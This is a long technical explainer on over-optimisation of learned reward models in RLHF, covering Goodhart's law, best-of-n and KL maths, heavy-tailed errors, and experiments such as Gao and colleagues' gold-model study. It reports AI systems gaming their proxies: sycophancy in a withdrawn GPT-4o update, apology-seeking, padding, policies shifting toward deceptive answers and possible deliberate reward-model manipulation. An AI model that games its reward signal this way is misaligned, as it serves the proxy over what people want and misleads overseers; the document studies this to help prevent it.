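# Over-optimising learned models of human preferences, and whether exploration can correct them

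## Preferences learned from comparisons, and how systems are optimised against them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, most often a language model, to behave in ways that people prefer but that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare the system's outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the system towards outputs that this network scores highly. The score is a measurable proxy for the true objective, which is what people actually want from the system and which no one observes in full. Up to a point, the system improves as the proxy score rises. Past that point, the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

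Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded it this way in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, but the economist Charles Goodhart had already put the idea forward in *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a paper on British monetary policy. Central banks had begun to set policy by whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked as targets. *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a post on a central-banking blog that appears to be by Goodhart himself, describes the remark as a throwaway line based on only limited observation. The law states only a general tendency, and experiments are needed to find out how soon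 and how badly a particular proxy fails.

### From comparisons to a reward model

People find it easier to compare outputs than to score them. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different model, and asks which is better. Most readers can answer, though few could say what would make one worth seven points out of ten.

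The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022, and Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, sets it out in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. The fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy, the policy from which optimisation starts. A policy here means the system seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt.

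In the second stage people see pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better of each pair. Developers then train a network, the reward model, to give every answer *a* a single number *r(a)* that accounts for those choices. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Statisticians have used this formula since the 1950s to rate players and predict wins in board games and sports, as Sun, Shen and Ton note. Under the formula, two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the human's choice. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

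Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by lowering the average loss over all pairs, where the loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

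The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change its output, and a score of 4 has no meaning on its own. A single score per answer also cannot represent a cycle in which people tend to prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. The comparisons constrain scores only for answers similar to those that people judged, and the network extrapolates to all others.

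### Training the policy

In the third stage the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle repeats many times. The usual target is the expected score less a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

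Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer drawn from the policy π, and β is a number the developer sets. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a policy gives only answers from a subset that makes up 1/400 of the reference policy's output, and keeps their relative proportions the same. Each of those answers is then 400 times as likely as under the reference policy, so the divergence is log 400, or about 6 nats.

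KL divergence is not strictly a distance, because swapping the two policies changes its value, but it is easy to estimate. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* that developers sample answers from the current policy, compute the log-probability of each under both policies, and subtract. They watch this figure during training, and a very large value usually means there is a bug or the model is broken.

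The penalised objective has an exact solution. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r(x, y)/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. When β is small, a modest difference in proxy score therefore makes the policy almost always choose the higher-scoring answer over the other, whether or not people prefer it.

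A separate reward model is not essential. Turning the solution around gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

and since both answers in a comparison share a prompt, the last term drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this fact to fit the policy straight to the human choices. The learned representation of preferences, meaning whatever the system has learned about what people want, then sits inside the policy as a set of probability ratios. It remains a proxy. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation persists across RLHF, DPO and methods that select among finished answers, and it can set in before training has gone through the data once.

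RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. Lambert's lecture describes such verifiable rewards as much less prone to over-optimisation. Developers still use reward models where no such check exists, as with tone, helpfulness or the quality of a poem.

### Best-of-n sampling

Optimisation against a proxy does not even require training. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws *n* answers from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The weights of the language model stay as they were, but the answers that reach the user follow a new distribution, and a larger *n* moves it further from the reference. The divergence is approximately

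log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking all possible answers by proxy score. Let *u* be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than a given one. For a single draw, *u* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* draws, it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1 when *n* is large. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

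For n = 1,000, log n is 6.91 and (n − 1)/n is 0.999, so the divergence is about 5.9 nats. For n = 10 it is 1.4. Each further tenfold increase in *n* adds roughly 2.3 nats, so the number of samples needed grows quickly with the divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed n = 60,000 to reach 10 nats.

Many papers, including theirs, treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound, and gave a simple case in which it is far too high. If a model has only two possible outputs, equally likely, best-of-n soon returns the better one almost every time. The true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is accurate when *n* squared times the probability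 of the most likely answer is far below one. At *n* = 1,000, this requires every answer to have a probability well under one in a million. Paragraphs of free text should meet this condition, but one-word answers will not.

KL divergence is a good measure of how strongly a single method has optimised, but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same improvement. A policy can also change in ways that increase KL divergence but don't affect the score.

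### Over-optimisation and overfitting

Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and then does worse on new examples of the same task. Lambert distinguishes the two in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook. An overfitted network fails to generalise even though the measure is sound, whereas an over-optimised policy learns to score higher on new prompts as well as old ones, but "the metric itself was never quite right".

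The two failures therefore need different tests. Fresh prompts expose an overfitted network, but to expose an over-optimised policy, someone must judge its answers by a standard other than the same reward model, whose errors carry over to the new prompts. The failures can also occur together, since a reward model that has overfitted its comparisons is a worse proxy. Lambert lists such overfitting as one of several sources of error, along with a network's inability to represent preferences fully, and regards it as an open question which source causes which failures.

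Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and repeated rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that happen to raise the score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In a commercial case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model validate almost anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's own metrics.

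### Measuring true quality with a gold reward model

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of a policy's answers at many points during optimisation, and collecting that many human judgements is too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons between pairs of the policy's answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the comparisons for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

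The method gives two curves for every run, one for the proxy score that the optimiser raises and one for the gold score, which represents the quality the proxy stands for. In the experiments, the gold curve first rose with the proxy curve and later fell. Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, the experimenters shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

A gold model may be too convenient a substitute for human judges. Its labels are perfectly consistent, whereas people disagree with one another and with themselves. It is correct by definition, so the experiment contains no mistaken feedback. The gold and proxy models in this study also had the same GPT-3 architecture, and if both overrated some kind of answer, the gap between the curves would not show it. The results therefore measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the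 gold model departs from what people want.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues used two gold models and policies from three model families, and found that gold reward levelled off while proxy reward kept rising. An earlier variant, described in Lambert's chapter, needs no gold model. In 2022, Bai and colleagues split a set of human comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This test starts from real human choices, but the two models may well share errors because they learned from the same kind of data. For a finished system, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

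### Two meanings of exploration

In reinforcement learning, exploration usually means trying varied actions to find those that earn more reward. A policy in RLHF does this whenever it samples answers and shifts towards the ones that score well, and best-of-n is the same kind of search. But the reward model stays fixed throughout, and its scores all derive from comparisons people made earlier. A longer search therefore finds answers with higher proxy scores but provides no new evidence about the true objective.

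Exploration can also mean producing outputs for people to judge, then refitting the reward model to the enlarged set of judgements. The word is best kept for this activity, because this is the one that can repair a proxy.

Suppose a reward model scores an apologetic answer three points higher than a plain one, although people prefer the plain one. A policy optimised for this score will apologise more, and drawing a million more samples from it will not change the three-point gap. If people compare the two answers and choose the plain one, the reward model can be refitted to that choice. The Bradley–Terry formula had given the choice a probability of under 5%, so the loss on this pair is 3.05. It would have been 0.05 if the plain answer had scored three points higher. Refitting narrows or reverses the gap, which reduces the policy's incentive to apologise.

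A reward model can also change during training without new human judgements. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes adapting it to the policy's internal states as they shift, so that the policy is no longer optimised against a fixed reward model. This may make better use of the existing comparisons, but it adds no evidence about what people prefer.

In practice search and judgement work together, because the optimised policy produces the apologetic answers, and comparisons collected before optimisation may contain few or none of them. Coverage is how well the judged data include the outputs that the optimised policy will produce. To improve it, developers can have people judge the current policy's answers, refit the reward model, optimise the policy again and repeat the cycle. This is called iterated RLHF.

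## Why optimisation seeks out a learned model's errors

Training a system against a reward model can go wrong even if the model is right on average. The model scores some answers too high and others too low, and in a random sample these errors largely cancel out. But optimisation keeps only the highest-scoring answers, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the model overrates it. The answers that remain are therefore overrated on average.

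*Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, illustrates the effect with an auction. If an item is worth $10 to every bidder and each bids an unbiased estimate of its value, the winner has probably bid too much. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the same thing happens to anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option will on average be worth 0.85 less than estimated. This disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected the paper's simulated figures, but this result still held.

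Arbital applies the argument to AI systems. A system that looks for very high scores will exploit flaws in its proxy even if it does not intend to, because such scores are unusually common where the proxy overrates options. A more capable system searches more options and so finds smaller flaws.

### When true value still rises

Suppose the proxy score is the sum of an answer's true value and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances add up to 2, so the proxy has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an expected proxy score of about 3.55.

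Only half of that is real. Gao and colleagues give the general rule for normal errors, which is that true value accounts for this share of the gain in proxy score:

Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

With equal variances the share is one half, and the expected true value of the chosen answer is about 1.77.

The proxy score overstates the true value of the chosen draw, but optimisation has still helped. True value rose from 0 to 1.77 with 100 draws, and it would reach 2.29 with 1,000. A perfect measure would have reached 2.51 with 100. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that picking the highest proxy score is still the best strategy in this case. Halving every score would correct the overestimate, but the ranking would stay the same, so the same draw would be chosen.

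### When errors differ in size

The result changes if the proxy is much less reliable for some options than for others. In one of Arbital's examples, five actions are worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Five others are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased. The highest estimate among the good actions is usually about 12, and at least one bad action beats it about 90% of the time. Picking the action with the highest estimate gives an average true value of about −17, compared with −5 for picking at random.

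*The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler's remedy is a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which discounts each estimate according to its uncertainty. Suppose the decision-maker initially believes actions are worth about −5, give or take 15. An estimate of 100 for one of the unreliable actions then shrinks to about −3, but an estimate of 10 for one of the reliable actions barely changes. According to Arbital, however, this works only if the starting belief and the assumed error sizes are correct, and a search over enough options will find the places where they are not.

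Optimisation can find a model's errors even when the model is accurate on average. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated best-of-n selection with errors whose size varied between answers, and in the worst case the chosen answer was worse than a random one. In one of the set-ups that failed, the proxy still ranked answers with 83% accuracy.

### A rare answer that scores highest

True value can also fall because of a flaw that affects very few answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad, with a true value of −10, but the learned model scores it above every ordinary answer. The ordinary answers behave as in the Gaussian example. Best-of-*n* returns a bad answer whenever its *n* draws include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

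| n | Expected true value without bad answers | Chance of returning a bad answer | Expected true value with bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 0.98 |
| 25 | 1.39 | 2.5% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | −5.5 |

True value peaks at around 25 draws, and by 200 draws the result is worse than a random answer, even though the proxy score rises throughout. This decline is hard to predict from the reference policy's ordinary behaviour, since the bad answers lower its average quality by only 0.01. An evaluator who checked 100 random answers would have a 90% chance of seeing no bad ones.

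Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same weakness, because the optimal policy weights answers by exp(r/β). If the ordinary answers all had the same score and the bad ones scored five points more, bad answers would make up 13% of the policy's output at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.5. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three outputs. The least acceptable one makes up 2% of the baseline and has the highest score, although score and acceptability are positively correlated across the baseline.

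### The tails of the error

When a proxy score is extremely high, either the true value or the error must be unusually large. Which is more likely depends on their tails, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values falls off. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential function. For example, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is bell-shaped but heavy-tailed. About one draw in 940 exceeds 10, compared with about one in 260 million for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

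Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, when errors are independent of true value, the effect of ever stricter selection depends on the tails of the two distributions. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected true value returns to the reference policy's average, erasing any gains from milder optimisation. This happens because an extreme score then almost always results from one huge error, so it carries almost no information about true value.

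*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes useless from harmful over-optimisation. If true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, expected true value rises and then stays flat as selection strengthens. If the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of true value, the proxy becomes negatively correlated with true value among the highest-scoring options, and further selection does harm.

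For such thick-tailed errors, they suggest a rough limit on safe selection. If the overall correlation between proxy and true value is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9, and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1%, roughly what best-of-100 does, requires a correlation of 0.99995. Few learned models of preferences are likely to be that accurate, so a high correlation on ordinary answers offers little reassurance if the errors have thick tails.

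The simulations in *Whether or Where?* agree with the theory. They used true values within a fixed range and up to 512 draws. Normal errors never produced a decline, while Student's t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom produced one at all six levels of correlation tested. Higher correlation made the decline later and smaller.

### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

Developers penalise KL divergence partly to keep the policy close to the reference, where they expect the reward model to be reliable. Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed error defeats this purpose, because for any target proxy reward and any limit on divergence, however small, some policy meets both.

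The proof constructs such a policy by making a tiny set of extremely high-scoring answers slightly more common. Suppose proxy rewards follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. About one answer in 900 billion then scores above 10,000, and these answers average 15,000. A policy that gives one of them once in every 1,000 replies, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises average reward by 15. Its divergence from the reference is only about 0.02 nats, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Its true quality hardly changes, because 999 of every 1,000 replies come from the same distribution as before. (This last step requires true value to have a light tail.)

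Best-of-n cannot do this, because it never makes an answer more than *n* times as likely as it was before selection. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a class of heavy-tailed rewards that excludes power laws, the proxy reward from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log *n*. This limits how much the proxy reward can rise, but true value can still decline.

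The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. No training run will find an answer with a probability of one in 900 billion by sampling alone. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and think that reward and divergence will more often grow together. They expect trouble when developers cap the divergence at a fixed value, because the policy can then keep raising its score by making its rare exploits more extreme. A bounded reward would prevent the catastrophic case, but would distort tasks such as stock trading, where very large gains and losses matter.

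They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores for 16,000 passages from a chat model looked roughly normal. Its scores for random strings were harder to classify. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found nothing useful to an optimiser. A policy that produced the best sequence found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. This is evidence for light tails in two fairly small models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

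### Errors that depend on true quality

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the theory for independent errors predicts that true value will keep rising, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of quality, because whatever makes a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer worse. They do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier-tailed errors than the models they tested.

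Light-tailed errors offer much less protection when they are not independent of true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but has large, unbiased, normally distributed errors for mediocre ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers, and true value stops growing.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses questions that have right and wrong answers, with normally distributed scores for each group. If right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the wider spread, best-of-n first becomes more accurate as *n* grows and then less accurate. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

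n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0. The crossover comes at about 3,000 draws if the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, but at about 7 draws if it is 1.5. A small increase in the spread of wrong answers' scores therefore turns a proxy that is safe for most purposes into one that fails almost at once.

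Dependence between true value and error can also make the heavy-tailed case worse. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) constructed an example in which large errors occur mainly at low true values. Expected true value then falls to its minimum instead of returning to the average, and it falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. If true value and error are jointly normal, dependence does little harm, and true value keeps rising as long as it varies more than the error does.

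### Four forms of failure, and the data that could reduce them

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts failures of proxies by cause into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms. These often occur together, but correcting each one requires different data.

The Gaussian example shows regressional failure, in which selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable, because any inexact measure departs from the goal at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest form to beat, since Bayesian discounting deals with it. Repeated judgements of the same answers could reduce it where the noise comes from disagreement between judges. Averaging four independent judgements per answer, instead of using one, would halve the error's standard deviation and raise the expected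 true value of the highest-scoring of 100 answers from 1.77 to 2.24. Repetition does not help if the proxy leaves out something important. A basketball team that drafts players by height, for example, would need to measure skill, because more careful measurements of height would not reveal it.

Extremal failure occurs when optimisation moves into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model trained on comparisons in which longer answers were always better may learn that length is good without limit, and the policy then produces answers far longer than any that people judged. They think extremal failure is the main cause of the fall in their gold scores, since under their assumptions regressional failure alone would only slow the rise.

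Manheim and Garrabrant identify two causes. The learned rule may be too simple, so that its errors are small on familiar answers and large on extreme ones. Or the relationship the rule describes may itself change at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. Collecting judgements of extreme answers could correct either problem, whereas more comparisons of ordinary answers would do little. If the rule is too simple, developers may also need a model that can represent a more complicated one.

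Causal failure occurs when an action changes the proxy without changing the goal. For example, if good answers are long because they contain more information, padding an answer raises its score but not its quality. Unlike extremal failure, this can happen even at ordinary lengths. Length and information usually go together, so typical comparisons cannot separate them. Comparisons that change one feature at a time could, such as a choice between an answer and a padded version of it.

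Adversarial failure requires another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example, possibly a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras for the reward. In RLHF, the policy would have to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues judged that their 2022 models were not powerful enough to do this, and warned that their measurements might not apply to models that are. Developers can collect judgements of answers designed to fool the reward model, but these cover only tricks already found, and an agent that adapts can switch to others. Evidence that the agent cannot influence, such as an independent check of its factual claims, should stay reliable for longer.

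### A geometric account for sequential decisions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the fall in true value without reference to noise. The paper covers tasks in which a system acts repeatedly and each action affects the state that follows. A policy corresponds to a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. All the achievable lists form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each reward function has a direction within this solid in which reward rises fastest.

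If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true objective's direction is less than 90°, moving a policy in the interior along the proxy's direction raises both rewards. Eventually the policy reaches a face, for instance because the frequency of some action has dropped to zero. It can then raise its proxy reward only by moving along the face, which may reduce true reward.

A single choice between three answers can show this. Suppose a poor answer has a proxy score and a true value of 0, a good answer has 1 for both, and a deceptive answer has a proxy score of 1.5 but a true value of 0.2. The policy starts by giving each answer equal probability and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy score fastest.

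| Stage | Poor | Good | Deceptive | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Poor answers run out | 0% | 40% | 60% | 1.30 | 0.52 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.50 | 0.20 |

At first the policy replaces poor answers with better ones, so both the proxy reward and the true reward rise. Once no poor answers remain, the policy can raise the proxy reward only by replacing good answers with deceptive ones.

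Reaching a face does not always cause a fall. A fall is less likely when the proxy's direction is close to the true one. It becomes more likely as optimisation continues, because each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction.

To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated random reward functions for small simulated environments, including grids, cliffs and branching trees. They blended pairs of reward functions to make proxies at varying distances from the true reward, then optimised each proxy more and more strongly. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This percentage depends on the environments and reward functions they chose, so it is not an estimate for language models. The experiment does show that the effect can occur without a neural network or any learning error.

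### What early stopping guarantees

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. The developer supplies an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the next step would gain less proxy reward per unit of distance moved than sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector after projection onto the space that contains the polytope.

If the bound is correct, true reward never falls before training stops. If the gain per unit of distance also shrinks steadily, as it does when the policy always takes the steepest path, the stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any policy on the path. In the three-answer example the actual angle is 68°, and any bound above about 19° stops training once the policy no longer gives poor answers. That avoids the fall from 0.52 to 0.20, but the policy still gives the deceptive answer 60%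 of the time.

The rule prevented a fall in every run, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops optimisation as soon as continuing would lower the reward under at least one reward function within the angle θ, even though most of the others would still give a higher reward. If the developer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the result is as bad as with unrestricted optimisation.

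Karwowski and colleagues sketch a way to recover the lost reward by combining the rule with new information. Whenever the rule would stop training, the developer obtains a more accurate proxy and a tighter bound on its angle, then continues training. They prove that this process ends at the best policy under the true reward if every bound is correct and the bounds shrink to zero. New human comparisons can make the proxy more accurate, but they do not provide a bound on its remaining error.

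## How much true quality is lost in controlled experiments

Strong optimisation against a proxy can make true quality rise more slowly, level off or fall, depending on the proxy's errors. Only experiments can show which of these happens with an actual reward model, and how soon. Gao and colleagues made the founding measurement, using a gold reward model in place of human judges.

### Two fitted curves

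Two simple formulas describe their gold scores well. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the reference policy. The gain in gold score is then approximately

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and from one proxy to another. In the best-of-n formula, α is the rate at which true quality initially rises, and β determines how soon the rise turns into a fall. The experimenters found both formulas by trial and error, not from theory. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the reference policy, because its slope is infinite there, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

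The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. Since KL divergence is *d* squared, the entire gain has gone at four times the divergence of the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly, and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. The formulas imply these shares of the peak gain:

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
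|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

The gold score has a broad peak, so a developer who misses it by a factor of two in KL divergence, in either direction, loses less than a fifth of the available gain. For example, if the gold score peaks at best-of-32 (2.5 nats), about 17% of the gain is lost at best-of-400 (5 nats) and all of it at best-of-60,000 (10 nats).

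Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula still held. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which rose roughly in proportion to *d*.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt are much more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 returned "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, which scored highest on both models.

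### Proxy size, data and policy size

True quality held up better under optimisation when the proxy was larger. Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size while keeping the amount of training data fixed and the policy at 1.2 billion parameters. For best-of-n, both constants, α and β, changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy, and only β changed, falling as size increased, so true quality peaked higher and after more optimisation.

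More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out pairs. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons only reduced the loss from 0.686 to 0.684, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Larger proxies needed about as much data as smaller ones to pass the threshold, but this result contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be specific to this set-up. The experimenters also found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

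The gold score of a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, although a more capable policy might be expected to exploit a proxy's flaws sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. These results are weak evidence about the most capable models, because they cover only two sizes, both small by current standards.

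A KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would, but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on training settings.

### The same curve without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but it still over-optimises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which differ in the loss they apply to each comparison. They also tried seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 then judged whether each model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

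With all three methods, the share of comparisons won rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Models with weak penalties did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost at once. The largest declined less, and with IPO little or not at all.

The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL divergence. But a parabola in *d*, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula did. The experiment therefore confirms that quality rises and then falls, but does not favour either formula.

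A developer cannot easily predict the decline from the training data. Under DPO and SLiC, how accurately a model's implicit reward picked the preferred summary had little or no relation to the quality of the summaries the model wrote. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found weak evidence that separate reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to answers that nobody has judged. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy. One person preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and no one saw the third. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the first two answers' probabilities. So a policy that gives those two 50% each fits the data as well as one that gives them 1% each and the third answer 98%. In a small simulation, training with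 each of the three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues left open how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on that gain from a simple model of the problem.

In the model there is a large stock of possible answers, whose true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability *p*. This number represents the overlap between prompts, and so how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another. People compare *M* pairs of answers, chosen without any knowledge of the true values. The policy can use the results in any way, provided that its average KL divergence from a reference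 policy that ignores true value is at most *K*. Its average gain in true value then cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The formula combines a limit on optimisation with a limit on information, and the smaller one applies.

The limit on optimisation comes from how rare good answers are under the reference policy. Let *X* be the amount by which an answer's true value exceeds the average. For any positive number *t*, the average of exp(tX) under the reference policy is at most exp(t²σ²/2), because *X* is normal. A standard inequality from information theory states that the average of any quantity *f* under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Setting f = tX gives

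t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by *t* and choosing the value that makes the right-hand side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ, gives a maximum gain of σ√(2K).

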